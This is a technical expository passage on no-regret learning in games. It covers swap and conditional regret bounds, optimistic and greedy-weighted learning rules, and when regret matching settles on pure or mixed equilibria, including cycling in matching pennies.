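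Their guarantees apply to the average of the players' joint mixed strategies, which can be close to a correlated equilibrium long before the record of actual play is. In a short game, a player with 10,000 actions might draw each action at most once. Conditional regret would then compare each action played with the best replacement for that round alone, so it could be large for the actual play even when it is small for the mixed strategies.

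### Learning at several speeds

The 2023 algorithms run several copies of an ordinary unconditional-regret learner, each at a different speed. In a game of a million rounds with three levels, the slow learner changes its mix every 10,000 rounds, the middle one every 100 rounds, and the fast one every round. Each learns from the average payoffs since its last change and restarts after 100 mixes, so the fast learner restarts every 100 rounds and the slow one runs for the whole game. In each round, the player uses the average of the three current mixes.

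To see why this limits swap regret, let S₀ be the average payoff of the best fixed action over the whole game. Let S₁, S₂ and S₃ be the averages if the best action can change every 10,000 rounds, every 100 rounds and every round. The slow learner's regret guarantee says that it earns at least S₀ − δ, for some small δ. Its mix stays the same for 10,000 rounds at a time, so no replacement of its actions could earn more than S₁. Its swap regret is therefore at most S₁ − S₀ + δ. The same argument gives S₂ − S₁ + δ for the middle learner and S₃ − S₂ + δ for the fast one. When the player averages the three, the intermediate terms cancel:

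$$\text{swap regret}\;\le\;\frac{S_3-S_0}{3}+\delta\;\le\;\frac13+\delta.$$

With d levels, the bound is 1/d + δ. A large gain from replacements at one speed must come from the difference between two successive benchmarks, and these differences sum to at most 1.

The number of actions, m, affects only M, the number of mixes each learner needs, which is about ln m / 2δ². The game lasts M^d rounds, so for a fixed target, its length grows as a power of ln m instead of in proportion to m. The player also doesn't have to calculate an invariant distribution. Dagan and colleagues' version works with any unconditional-regret learner, even when the number of actions is infinite, so it proves that some infinite games have approximate correlated equilibria.

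### The price in accuracy

A target of ε requires more than 1/ε levels, and each additional level multiplies the length of the game by M. Peng and Rubinstein's explicit bound is (16 ln m / ε²)^(2/ε) rounds. For a target of 0.1, this is about 10⁷¹ rounds with 10 actions and 10⁸³ with 10,000, compared with 1,150 and 4.6 million in the table. The method needs fewer rounds than the older bound when the target is loose and there are very many actions. With a billion actions and a target of 0.5, three levels need about 52 million rounds, compared with 41 billion under the older bound.

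Neither group could have avoided a number of rounds that grows exponentially in 1/ε. Peng and Rubinstein prove that average swap regret cannot fall faster than about 1/log T until the number of rounds T is nearly as large as the number of actions m. In that range, halving the target regret ε roughly squares the minimum number of rounds. So no learning rule can guarantee the target in a number of rounds polynomial in both ln m and 1/ε, as is possible for unconditional regret. The proof leaves open whether the number of rounds has to depend on ln m raised to the power 1/ε.

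In Dagan and colleagues' proof, the adversary arranges the actions in a binary tree and works through its root-to-leaf paths from left to right. In each round, one action on the current path earns a reward of 1, and actions further down are more likely to be the one rewarded. A player who chooses an action above the bottom regrets not choosing the next one down. But the player could cancel that regret by keeping the same action after the path moves to the other branch, when the lower action is no longer rewarded. To prevent this, the adversary gives each point in the tree two actions and tosses a coin halfway through that point's time on the path to decide whether to switch from one to the other. Often enough, the player's action and the better one below it stop earning rewards at the same time, so the regret remains.

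When a player sees only the payoff of the action they chose, the two regrets take closer to the same number of rounds to remove. Removing unconditional regret then takes at least order m rounds, since the player has to try every action. Dagan and colleagues show that for a fixed target, removing swap regret takes only a power of ln m times as many. The gap is also small for computing equilibria. Li, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Quantum Algorithms for Computing (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria of General-Sum Games*, count the payoffs an algorithm has to look up. For a fixed accuracy, that number is nearly proportional to the number of players times the number of actions, for both correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. Their quantum algorithms replace the number of actions with its square root in both cases.

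### Why predictable opponents help

Against an adversary, regret grows like √T because one round may reveal nothing about the next. In a fixed game, a player's expected payoffs change only when the others change their mixes. If everyone moves slowly, the last round is a good forecast of the next one. *Optimistic Hedge* is exponential weights with the latest payoffs counted twice, as if they were about to recur. Chen and Peng (2020), in *Hedging in games*, use the following bound on its total unconditional regret:

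$$\frac{2\ln m}{\eta}+\eta\sum_t\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|_\infty^2-\frac{1}{4\eta}\sum_t\|p_{t+1}-p_t\|_1^2.$$

Here u_t lists the expected payoff of each action in round t, and p_t lists the probabilities the player gives those actions. The second term measures forecasting errors by the largest change in any action's expected payoff. The third term is a credit for changes in the player's own mix, measured by the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities.

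In a two-player game, one player's payoffs cannot change by more than the other player moves. In the sum of the two bounds, each player's credit therefore covers the other's forecasting errors, provided η is at most 1/2. With η = 1/2, the two regrets sum to at most 8 ln m + 1, or about 19 for ten actions, however long the game lasts. If the game is also zero-sum, the sum of the average regrets measures how far the players' average mixes are from optimal, so that distance shrinks like 1/T.

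In other games, a bound on the sum of the players' regrets is not enough, because one player's regret can be very negative while another's is large. The forecast is also essential. Chen and Peng prove that, for any fixed learning rate, ordinary Hedge leaves at least one player with regret of order √T in some two-action game. In matching pennies, the players' mixes drift away from 50–50 until one player shows the same side almost every time for about √T rounds, during which one of them loses steadily.

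### From the square root to a constant

The table shows how total regret grows with the number of rounds, leaving out the dependence on the size of the game.

| | Unconditional regret | Swap regret |
|---|---|---|
| Against an adversary | √T | √T |
| Same rule for all, 2015 | T^(1/4) | – |
| 2020 | T^(1/6), two players | T^(1/4) |
| 2021–2022 | log⁴ T, then log T | log⁴ T, then log T |
| 2026 | constant | constant |

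Results for swap regret improved more slowly because the player's mix is an invariant distribution, which can change a lot when the numbers it is computed from barely change. Chen and Peng noticed that Hedge changes those numbers only by small percentages. The invariant distribution is a ratio of sums of products, with m − 1 factors in each product, so small percentage changes in the factors lead to limited percentage changes in the result. By running Blum and Mansour's copies with Optimistic Hedge, they reduced the rounds needed for a two-player correlated equilibrium from order m ln m / ε² to m ln m / ε^(4/3). At a target of 0.001, that is a hundredth as many rounds if the constants are similar.

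In 2021, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich showed that under Optimistic Hedge the payoffs change smoothly, and so do the changes, the changes in those changes, and so on. They used this to lower the bound on total unconditional regret to order log⁴ T. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2022) extended the result to conditional and swap regret in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-player General-Sum Games*. Their bound for conditional regret has the same order as the unconditional bound, and their bound for swap regret is m times larger. The factor of m comes from adding up the mistakes, as it does against an adversary.

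A later result improved the swap regret bound to order n m^(5/2) log T for n players with m actions each, according to *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026). With 10,000 actions, m^(5/2) is ten billion, so this guarantee is better than the √T one only in extremely long games. The paper itself achieves logarithmic swap regret even if the players don't know the range of payoffs.

*Cautious Optimism* (2025) deals with negative regret directly by making a player learn more slowly when doing much better than every fixed action. Total unconditional regret is then logarithmic in T and grows only with the square of ln m. In 2026, several papers removed the dependence on T altogether. One of them, *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026), uses a form of regret matching that slightly raises or lowers each action's weight according to how it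 did in the last round. Each player's total regret never exceeds 96√n(2 + ln m), which is about 584 for two players with ten actions. Ordinary Hedge therefore needs fewer rounds to guarantee any average regret above about 0.002, but to guarantee 0.0001 it needs 115 million rounds, while the new rule needs 6 million.

Ha proved in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) that Optimistic Hedge with a fixed learning rate also has bounded regret. But the bound can grow exponentially in the number of players times the number of actions, according to another 2026 result cited by Ha and Luo in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026). Ha and Luo avoid this by adapting the learning rate, and their bound, like Soleymani and Piliouras's, is of order √n ln m.

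Bounds on swap regret now match those on unconditional regret in their dependence on T. *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (Pollatos and Marchesi, 2026) reports that Tsuchiya brought swap regret below logarithmic growth in T and Mai then made it independent of T. The bounds still differ in their dependence on the number of actions, which is polynomial for swap regret and logarithmic for unconditional regret.

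All these fast rates assume that players learn their exact expected payoffs against the others' mixes. If they see only the actions drawn, their payoffs vary from round to round even when no one changes their mix, which makes the forecasts much less useful.

### Greedy weighting

Calculating exact expected payoffs takes a lot of computation in a game with many players. With seven players and ten actions each, there are ten million combinations. *Equilibrium Finding in Normal-Form Games Via Greedy Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Lerer and Brown, 2022) therefore uses sampled actions and changes how the rounds are averaged. Ordinary regret matching counts every round equally. *Greedy weighting* gives each new round the weight that minimises the sum of all players' squared positive regrets. For example, suppose nine rounds leave a single positive regret with an average of 0.2, and the next round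 contributes −0.3. Equal weights reduce the average to 0.15, but a weight of 6 for the new round reduces it to zero.

Greedy weighting finds Hannan equilibria when it uses unconditional regrets and correlated equilibria when it uses conditional regrets. The weight depends on every player's regrets, so the method can compute an equilibrium, but players could not follow it independently. The weighted record of play approaches the equilibrium set, but the actual record may not.

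The proven rate for greedy weighting is still 1/√T, but it converged much faster in experiments. In random seven-player games, Zhang and colleagues found that it approached correlated equilibria several orders of magnitude faster than earlier weightings, which all converged at roughly 1/√T. They also tested it on the opening turn of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game with simultaneous moves, using a neural network to estimate the payoffs. There it approached Hannan equilibria orders of magnitude faster than the best fixed schedule did, and correlated equilibria significantly faster. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it needed a third to a half as many rounds.

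The equilibria also tended to be better for the players. After 1,000 rounds of random seven-player games, total payoffs averaged 4.16 with greedy weighting and 3.50 with equal weights, which is the total expected if all seven players chose at random. The advantage took longer to appear in games with more actions. In two-player zero-sum games where exact mixes were practical to compute, some older methods did better.

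They also made a riskier change, cutting the inertia in Hart and Mas-Colell's rule almost to zero. This sped up convergence in large random games, but with so little inertia, the two mismatched drivers from the last section would keep switching at the same time for billions of rounds.

In theory, the 2026 rules have superseded greedy weighting, since their average regret shrinks like 1/T. But they need exact expected payoffs, which greedy weighting does not, so they have not clearly replaced it for the problem it was designed for. Soleymani and Piliouras list constant regret with noisy payoffs as an open question.

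### Games with several moves

In a game with several moves, such as poker, an action in the sense used so far is a complete plan for every situation the player might face. Twenty decisions with two choices each give about a million plans. The bound for unconditional regret depends only on the logarithm of that number, so the table's formula gives about 700 rounds for a target of 0.1, compared with over 700 million for swap regret. Players can also remove unconditional regret without listing the plans, by tracking regret separately at each decision point.

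The 2023 algorithms can reduce swap regret here to any fixed target in time polynomial in the size of the game. But Pollatos and Marchesi cite a 2024 proof that if the target shrinks polynomially as the game grows, the number of rounds needed may grow faster than any polynomial.

Researchers therefore also study regrets between the two extremes. In a *trigger* deviation, the player follows the recommended plan until it recommends a particular move at a particular decision point, then switches to a fixed continuation. *Linear* swap regret covers a larger set of deviations, including ones in which the player first asks what the plan would have recommended in a different situation.

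Pollatos and Marchesi show the difference with a student who is either good or bad and sends one of two signals to a professor. The professor accepts only the signal recommended to good students. A bad student who knows only their own recommendation is accepted half the time whether they obey it or switch, so no trigger deviation helps. If the student can ask what signal a good student would have been told to send, they can send that signal and always be accepted. That raises the student's average payoff from 3.5 to 5.

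*Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) proves that linear swap regret against an adversary must grow at least like d√T, where d is the dimension of the strategy set. When all players use Pollatos and Marchesi's rule and never forget their own earlier moves and observations, their linear swap regret grows only like log T, with a factor polynomial in the size of the game.

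## When does play settle on a pure equilibrium?

If every player uses regret matching with inertia, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. That set may be large, and the theorem does not establish whether the players ever stop changing their actions. Hart and Mas-Colell say they know little about this, but they observe that the record either converges to a pure Nash equilibrium or lies outside the set of correlated equilibria in infinitely many rounds.

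### Why play stops inside the set

Suppose that from some round on, the record is always a correlated equilibrium. Then no player has positive conditional regret, so the probability of switching is zero and everyone repeats their last action. The players therefore play the same combination s in every later round, and its share of the record goes to 1. Because the set of correlated equilibria is closed, playing s with certainty is also a correlated equilibrium, and a correlated equilibrium that puts all its probability on one combination is a pure Nash equilibrium.

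A similar argument covers a record that enters the set, even if it later leaves. While the record is inside, the players repeat s, so it moves in a straight line towards s. If s is a pure Nash equilibrium, both ends of that line are in the set. The set is convex, so the whole line is in it too, and no one switches again. If s is not a Nash equilibrium, it lies outside the set, so the record must leave after finitely many rounds, and some player then regrets the action they are currently playing.

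The two possibilities can overlap. Suppose that on the first day one driver keeps left and a second keeps right, and that both keep left from then on. The second driver's total regret for having kept right stays at 1, because that driver never keeps right again. After t days the average regret is 1/t, which is always positive, so the record stays outside the set forever even as it converges to a pure equilibrium.

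The observation rules out convergence to any correlated equilibrium in the interior of the set, where every joint distribution close enough to it is also a correlated equilibrium. A record converging to such a point would eventually stay in the set, so the players would stop switching and the record would converge to a pure equilibrium instead. The traffic light is an interior equilibrium, because obeying beats disobeying by a clear margin on both red and green, and small changes in the shares do not alter that. Drivers who use regret matching with inertia therefore cannot converge to taking equal turns. If their record comes close to equal turns just after the first driver has gone and the second has stopped, neither has any regret, and the second driver waits forever. Hart and Mas-Colell add that the record might still come near such a point again and again, provided it leaves each time.

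### Must a limit be pure?

White and colleagues cite Hart and Mas-Colell for a stronger claim, that if regret matching converges to a point, the point is a pure Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies refutes it. Write ψ(HT) for the probability that the matcher shows heads and the mismatcher tails, and so on. The four inequalities for a correlated equilibrium form a circle:

$$\psi(HH)\ge\psi(HT)\ge\psi(TT)\ge\psi(TH)\ge\psi(HH).$$

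Under the first and third conditions, the matcher does not gain by disobeying, and under the other two, neither does the mismatcher. All four probabilities must therefore equal 1/4, which is the mixed Nash equilibrium. The game has no pure equilibrium. Since the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1, and the mixed equilibrium is the only point in that set, the record converges to it.

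This is consistent with Hart and Mas-Colell's observation. The record can equal the equilibrium exactly only when the number of rounds is a multiple of four, and the next round always moves it away again. The record approaches the equilibrium set from outside, and a set consisting of one point has no interior. Their argument does establish that a limit that is not pure must lie on the boundary of the set.

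White and colleagues also make this claim about unconditional regret matching. The same game is a counterexample, because each player has only two actions and the Hannan set is therefore the same single point.

### What players do without positive regret

Hart and Mas-Colell's argument works because, under their formula, a player without regret repeats the last action. Unconditional regret matching lacks this inertia, so the two drivers in the earlier example could alternate between left and right together. Their record converges to an even mixture of "both left" and "both right". This mixture is an interior correlated equilibrium of the driving game, and so the kind of limit that inertia excludes.

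A second difference is that under the unconditional rule, positive regret never disappears once it has arisen, so the record then stays outside the Hannan set permanently. This happens to drivers who fail to coordinate once and then keep left forever, and also to players in matching pennies who never settle. Being outside the set infinitely often therefore does not show whether play has settled.

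Authors fill the gap in different ways. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) has the player repeat the last mix. The table applies each convention to two drivers who both kept left on the first day, so each has a regret of 0 for left and −1 for right.

| Source | With no positive regret, play | The two drivers |
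|---|---|---|
| Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000 | Anything | May alternate forever |
| Hart and Mas-Colell, 1999 | An action with zero regret, if there is one | Keep left |
| Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, main version | One fixed action | Settle on one side by the third day |
| Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, alternative | A best reply to past play | Keep left |
| Neller and Lanctot | An even mix | Match the next day with probability 1/2 |
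| White and colleagues, suggestion | One's own past frequencies | Keep left |
| Anagnostides and colleagues | The last mix | Keep left if they chose it with certainty |

A player who never develops a positive regret keeps playing the fixed action, which comes ever closer to being a best reply to the opponent's past play. This happens because playing an action leaves its own total regret unchanged, so its average regret goes to zero.

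White and colleagues expect their suggestion to end with everyone playing a Hannan equilibrium. It may not, because if each player reproduces their own frequencies independently, their actions are no longer correlated. In the earlier game with four actions, the players had no regret while they divided their time between (1,1) and (2,2), earning 2 each. If each tossed a coin to choose between 1 and 2, they would match only half the time and earn 1 on average, while always playing 3 would earn 1.5. They would then have positive regrets again and return to the ordinary rule.

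The results below need a convention only to rule out histories like that of the alternating drivers, and either a best reply or a fixed action is enough.

### The link to fictitious play

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk use regret matching's growing resemblance to fictitious play to work out where play ends up. Let x_t be the frequencies with which a player has used each action, and let a_t stand for the action played in round t, written as a mix that gives it probability 1. Then

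$$x_t-x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{t}\,(a_t-x_{t-1}).$$

The frequencies move a small step towards the latest action. In fictitious play, that action is an exact best reply to the opponent's frequencies. In regret matching, it is an approximate best reply, and the error goes to zero as the regrets do.

For two-player games, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that the long-run frequencies of regret matching form a set that is *internally chain transitive* for continuous-time fictitious play. Any two points of such a set can be connected, without leaving it, by following continuous fictitious play for arbitrarily long stretches with tiny jumps between them. Finding all such sets in a game therefore identifies everywhere regret matching can end up.

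Regret matching has to be compared with the continuous-time version of fictitious play, even though it takes place in separate rounds. In one of Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's examples, the row player has a safe action that always pays √2/(1 + √2), or about 0.59. Of the other two actions, one pays 1 against the column player's L and nothing against R, and the other pays √2 against R and nothing against L. The safe action is a best reply only if the column player's share of L is exactly √2/(1 + √2). That number is irrational, but the share is rational after any finite number of rounds, so ordinary fictitious play never chooses the safe action after the first round. The share does converge to that number, however, so the safe action comes arbitrarily close to being a best reply, and a regret matcher might use it in a share of the rounds that doesn't shrink to zero. In continuous time the share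 of L can equal the irrational value, which makes the safe action an exact best reply.

The result covers other rules that choose only actions with positive regret. It also covers exponential weights if the response to average regret grows stronger over time, as it does when η shrinks like 1/√t.

### Strict equilibria

A pure Nash equilibrium s is *strict* if any player who deviated alone would lose by it. Strict equilibria trap regret matching. Let payoffs lie between 0 and 1, suppose each lone deviation from s costs at least g, and let s make up a share 1 − q of the record. For any action k other than the player's part in s,

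$$D(k)\;\le\;q-(1-q)\,g,$$

because k would have lost at least g in the rounds at s and gained at most 1 in each of the others. The right-hand side is negative when q is less than g/(1 + g). With g = 0.25, this happens once s fills more than 80 per cent of the record. From then on, no player has a positive regret for anything except their part in s. Everyone plays s, its share rises further, and the condition holds in every later round. A player with no positive regret at all does the same under the best-reply convention. With inertia, the same bound applies to the conditional regrets for having played one's part in s, so players who have reached s stay there.

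Play thus stops changing after a finite number of rounds, although the influence of earlier rounds on the record takes longer to fade. If a game has several strict equilibria, the early rounds determine which one the players reach. For example, if two drivers choose different sides of the road on the first day, chance determines whether they both end up driving on the left or on the right.

Players using exponential weights cannot lock in like this, because the method never gives an action zero probability, but they come close quickly. *Exponentially Fast Convergence to (Strict) Equilibrium via Hedging* (Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos, 2016) shows that if players start near a strict equilibrium, see their exact expected payoffs and keep η fixed, the distance of their mixes from the equilibrium is at most a constant times e^(−gηt). Here g is the payoff a player loses by deviating, and the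 rate does not depend on the number of players or actions. With g = 0.25 and η = 0.2, the bound shrinks by a factor of about 150 every hundred rounds. If the players see only the actions drawn, an unlucky run can move them away from the equilibrium permanently. They can bring the probability of staying as close to 1 as they like by making their reaction to each round small enough and shrinking it over time. In a game like the prisoner's dilemma, where one strict equilibrium attracts play from everywhere, Cohen and colleagues prove convergence from any starting point with probability 1.

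Viossat and Zapechelnyuk extend the trapping argument from single combinations to groups of actions. A group is *closed under rational behaviour* if, whenever players expect the others to stay within it, all their best replies lie within it too. This alone does not trap regret matching, because players also use replies that only beat their average payoff so far, and these may lie outside the group. But if the record is close to a Hannan equilibrium that uses only the group's actions, the average payoff is already at least as high as the best fixed reply would earn, and actions outside the group then have negative regret. They show that late in the game, a record close enough to such equilibria stays close to them with probability as near 1 as desired.

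### Dominance-solvable games

In some games, repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated actions leaves one combination of actions. Regret matching carries out this elimination. Once regrets are small enough, players stop using strictly dominated actions, whose share of the record then shrinks towards zero. Another action may be worse than some alternative by at least δ whenever the other players avoid the eliminated actions. Once the eliminated actions are rare enough in the record, the alternative is still better by more than δ/2 against the others' past play. The player therefore drops the worse action when the largest regret falls below δ/2. After finitely many such stages, only one combination remains, and everyone plays it in every later round.

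The argument depends on regret matching as well as on the absence of regret. In Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's game with equal payoffs, which is dominance-solvable, the Hannan set includes an even mixture of three combinations. That mixture belongs even to the *reduced* Hannan set, in which each player's largest regret is exactly zero. Scripted players could reach it without unconditional regret, but regret matching does not lead there. If everyone's conditional regret vanishes, the record converges to the surviving combination whatever rule the players use, because that combination is the only correlated equilibrium.

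### Potential games

A *potential game* has a function Φ of the players' actions, called a potential, that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. If all players have the same payoff function, as the two drivers do, that function is a potential. Congestion games, such as the choice between roads, also have potentials. Every potential game has a pure equilibrium, because at the combination of actions with the highest Φ, no player can gain by changing action alone.

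In *Regret-based continuous-time dynamics* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell proved that when two players use regret-based rules in a potential game, play approaches the set of Nash equilibria. Most of the paper treats time as continuous, but for this result they also give a proof for separate rounds. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk later obtained a shorter proof from the link to fictitious play, and the reason is easiest to see there. Let x and y be the two players' frequencies, and let x* and y* be the best replies towards which they are moving. In continuous fictitious play,

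$$t\,\frac{d\Phi(x,y)}{dt}=\big[\Phi(x^*,y)-\Phi(x,y)\big]+\big[\Phi(x,y^*)-\Phi(x,y)\big].$$

Each bracket is what one player would gain by switching from their frequencies to a best reply, so neither can be negative. The potential rises until both brackets are zero, which happens only at a Nash equilibrium. Regret matching adds errors that vanish, and the frequencies can converge only to a connected set of Nash equilibria with the same payoffs.

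The theorem rules out many Hannan equilibria as outcomes of regret matching. For example, the game with penalised duplicates is a potential game, so regret matching cannot end at its Hannan equilibrium made of dominated actions. But the theorem does not guarantee a *pure* equilibrium. The drivers' frequencies are also in equilibrium if each driver keeps left half the time, and the proof does not exclude this.

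Players can also do very badly even when their frequencies converge to an equilibrium. The earlier game in which two players using fictitious play never coordinated is a potential game. Their frequencies converged to the mixed equilibrium, but both earned nothing. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk point out that this can't happen with regret matching. The largest regret goes to zero, so a player's average payoff approaches what a best reply to the opponent's frequencies would earn. If the frequencies approach an equilibrium, this is the equilibrium payoff, about 0.59 in that game.

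With three or more players, each player replies to the joint record of the others, which may be correlated. The theory behind Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's theorem does not cover this case, and they extend the theorem only to games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate two-player interactions. For other games with three or more players, they leave the formal link to fictitious play open.

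### Fading memory in weakly acyclic games

Marden, Arslan and Shamma (2007), in *Regret Based Dynamics*, changed the rule to obtain a stronger result for *weakly acyclic* games with any number of players. In these games, players can reach a pure equilibrium from any combination of actions by switching one at a time to better replies. All potential games are weakly acyclic, because each such switch raises Φ and there are only finitely many combinations. Some games without a potential are too. One example is matching pennies with a third action for the matcher, which always pays the matcher 2 and pays the mismatcher 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Better replies can still cycle through the original four combinations, which is impossible in a potential game, but the matcher can leave the cycle from any of them by switching to the third action.

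The modified rule has two new features. Players discount old regrets exponentially, giving a fixed weight ρ to the newest round:

$$\tilde D_t(k)=(1-\rho)\,\tilde D_{t-1}(k)+\rho\,\big[u(k,b_t)-u(a_t,b_t)\big].$$

The players also have inertia, meaning they repeat their last action with some probability regardless of their regrets. With these changes, play itself converges to a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1.

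To see why, suppose there are no payoff ties. Inertia gives the players some chance of repeating any combination s for a long time. With ρ = 0.1, rounds more than 44 steps back have less than 1 per cent of the weight, so the regrets soon depend almost entirely on s. Each player then has positive regret for exactly those actions that would improve on s. There is also some chance that one player makes the next switch on the path to a pure equilibrium while the others repeat their actions. Because the path is finite, the probability of completing it this way is positive and does not shrink as the game goes on, so play eventually reaches the equilibrium. If the players then repeat it long enough, all their regrets for other actions become negative, and no one switches again.

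This argument would fail under the original rule, because old regrets take longer to fade the longer the game has run. The modified rule loses the universal guarantee, however, because an opponent can again exploit the inertia. If a matcher repeats the last choice at least 60 per cent of the time, a mismatcher who always plays the opposite of that choice keeps the matcher's unconditional regret at 0.1 or more in the long run.

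### How long settling can take

The results so far show where play ends up but not when. Anagnostides and colleagues study potential games in which players see their exact expected payoffs. They examine how soon the players' current mixed strategies, rather than their past frequencies of play, form an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. The time this takes depends heavily on a small detail of the learning rule.

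*Regret matching⁺*, which Tammelin introduced in 2014, resets every negative total regret to zero after each round. Suppose a player using this rule could gain G by switching from the current mix to a best reply, and let r be the sum of the player's total regrets after the round. If the other players keep their mixes fixed, the player's next mix earns at least G²/r more than the current one. In a potential game, the potential Φ rises by the same amount. Therefore, if players take turns updating, and only players who could gain more than ε update, each round before equilibrium raises Φ by at least ε²/r.

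Since r grows no faster than m√t for a player with m actions, these increases add up to at least ε²√T/m after T rounds. Their total cannot exceed the range of Φ, so the players reach an ε-equilibrium after about (m × range of Φ)²/ε⁴ rounds. With ten actions, a range of 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about a million rounds.

Players settle faster here when their regret is low. The number of rounds needed would grow only like 1/ε² if their total regrets stayed bounded, but the same calculation would give only an exponential bound if regrets grew in proportion to t. Discounting keeps the totals bounded, and Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it achieves the 1/ε² rate. Cutting all regrets by a quarter each round lowers the bound in the example from a million rounds to about 2,000.

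Turn-taking matters for these proofs because players who all move at once can overshoot. Anagnostides and colleagues prove convergence for simultaneous moves too, but their bound for the standard version, which starts with zero regrets, grows like 1/ε⁸. The bound returns to 1/ε⁴ if the players begin with suitably large regrets, or if the game is symmetric and they all start from the same mixed strategy. In all these cases the equilibrium may be mixed.

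Ordinary regret matching keeps negative regrets, which can delay a player's switch to a better action for a very long time. Suppose one action yields 1 and another yields 0, but earlier rounds have left the first with a total regret of −1,000 and the second with +1,000. The player will use the second action for a thousand rounds before there is any chance of choosing the first. Under regret matching⁺, the first action would have started from zero and received some probability after one round.

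Anagnostides and colleagues use this weakness to prove a lower bound. In their game, two players always receive the same payoff, and they take turns changing action to raise it step by step. At each step, the only action that would raise the payoff has built up negative regret, and neither player changes action until that regret has been offset. These waits grow exponentially. With m actions each, the players can need on the order of m^(cm) rounds, for some constant c > 0, to reach even a rough equilibrium. This holds whether they move simultaneously or in turn, and also when they start by playing all their actions with equal probability.

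In this class of games, the record of play reaches an ε-approximate Hannan equilibrium at the usual rate, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². The players' mixed strategies, however, need a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε to reach an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium.

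## When does play reach a mixed equilibrium?

In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Players can approach this equilibrium in three senses. Their *average frequencies* converge if each player shows heads in about half of all rounds. The *joint distribution* converges if each of the four combinations occurs in about a quarter of all rounds. Their *current mixes*, the probabilities they use in a given round, converge if both players end up choosing heads or tails with equal probability in each round.

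If the current mixes converge to the equilibrium, the joint distribution does too, because the players draw their actions independently in each round. The joint distribution determines the frequencies. Neither implication holds in reverse, and *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) treats the three as separate goals. Players who alternate between both showing heads and both showing tails have the right frequencies but the wrong joint distribution. If they instead go through the four combinations in a fixed order, the joint distribution is right, but the current mixes are wrong because neither player randomizes.

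| What may converge | If everyone's unconditional regret vanishes | If everyone's conditional regret vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Average frequencies | Optimal in two-player zero-sum games | Optimal in two-player zero-sum games |
| Joint distribution | Approaches the Hannan set | Approaches the correlated equilibria |
| Current mixes | No guarantee | No guarantee |

In every game with two actions per player, the Hannan set and the set of correlated equilibria are the same. In matching pennies, that set contains only the Nash equilibrium, so eliminating either kind of regret also brings the joint distribution of play to that equilibrium. The last row of the table is empty for both regrets because each is an average over the whole record, and average play can match the equilibrium while the players' current mixes keep changing.

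### Cycles in matching pennies

Exponential weights belong to a family of rules called *follow the regularised leader*. In each of these rules, the player chooses the mix that maximises total past payoff minus a penalty for extreme mixes. An entropy-based penalty gives exponential weights, and a quadratic penalty gives a form of gradient ascent.

Let p and q be the probabilities of heads for the matcher and the mismatcher. If both use exponential weights in continuous time and see each other's mixes, the log odds of heads change at the rate at which heads out-earns tails:

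$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=2q-1,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=1-2p.$$

So the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) never changes. It equals 1/16 at the equilibrium and is smaller everywhere else, so players who start away from the equilibrium never converge to it. Suppose they start at p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, where the product is 0.04. The mismatcher moves towards tails, and the matcher follows. By the time p has fallen to 0.5, q is 0.2. Then p falls to 0.2 as q climbs back to 0.5. After that, q rises to 0.8, and eventually both return to their starting values.

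Over a full circuit each player's log odds return to their starting value, so heads and tails must have given that player the same total payoff. This is possible only if the opponent showed heads half the time on average. The average frequencies over a circuit therefore equal the equilibrium frequencies, and each player's average regret shrinks like 1/t, although the mixes circle the equilibrium at the same distance forever.

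*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that this behaviour is general. In any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path under these rules returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The result holds even if the players use different penalties, and it extends to networks of players who each play zero-sum games with their neighbours. If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and keep shifting among the rest. Their mixes can converge only if the game has a unique equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure.

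In separate rounds, the cycle becomes an outward spiral. To see this for the quadratic penalty, let x and y be the amounts by which p and q exceed 1/2. As long as both players use both actions, the rule adds cy to x and subtracts cx from y in each round, where c is the step size. The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², is therefore multiplied by 1 + c² every round. With c = 0.1, a distance of 0.1 becomes about 0.16 after a hundred rounds.

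### Counting the latest round twice

An optimistic version of the same rule reverses the spiral. Each player replaces the opponent's current position by a forecast, twice the latest position minus the one before, so the matcher adds c(2y_t − y_{t−1}) to x. After the first few rounds, the squared distance changes each round by the factor

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{1-4c^2}}{2},$$

which is below 1 for any positive c up to 1/2. With c = 0.1 the squared distance shrinks by about 1 per cent a round, and a distance of 0.1 falls to about 0.06 after a hundred rounds. In the ordinary rule, each player responds to where the opponent was, which is always slightly behind the opponent's motion around the circle. The forecast more than makes up for the lag.

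Low regret alone does not explain this convergence. The continuous-time rules that cycle forever also keep total regret bounded, so a regret bound, however strong, does not guarantee that current mixes settle.

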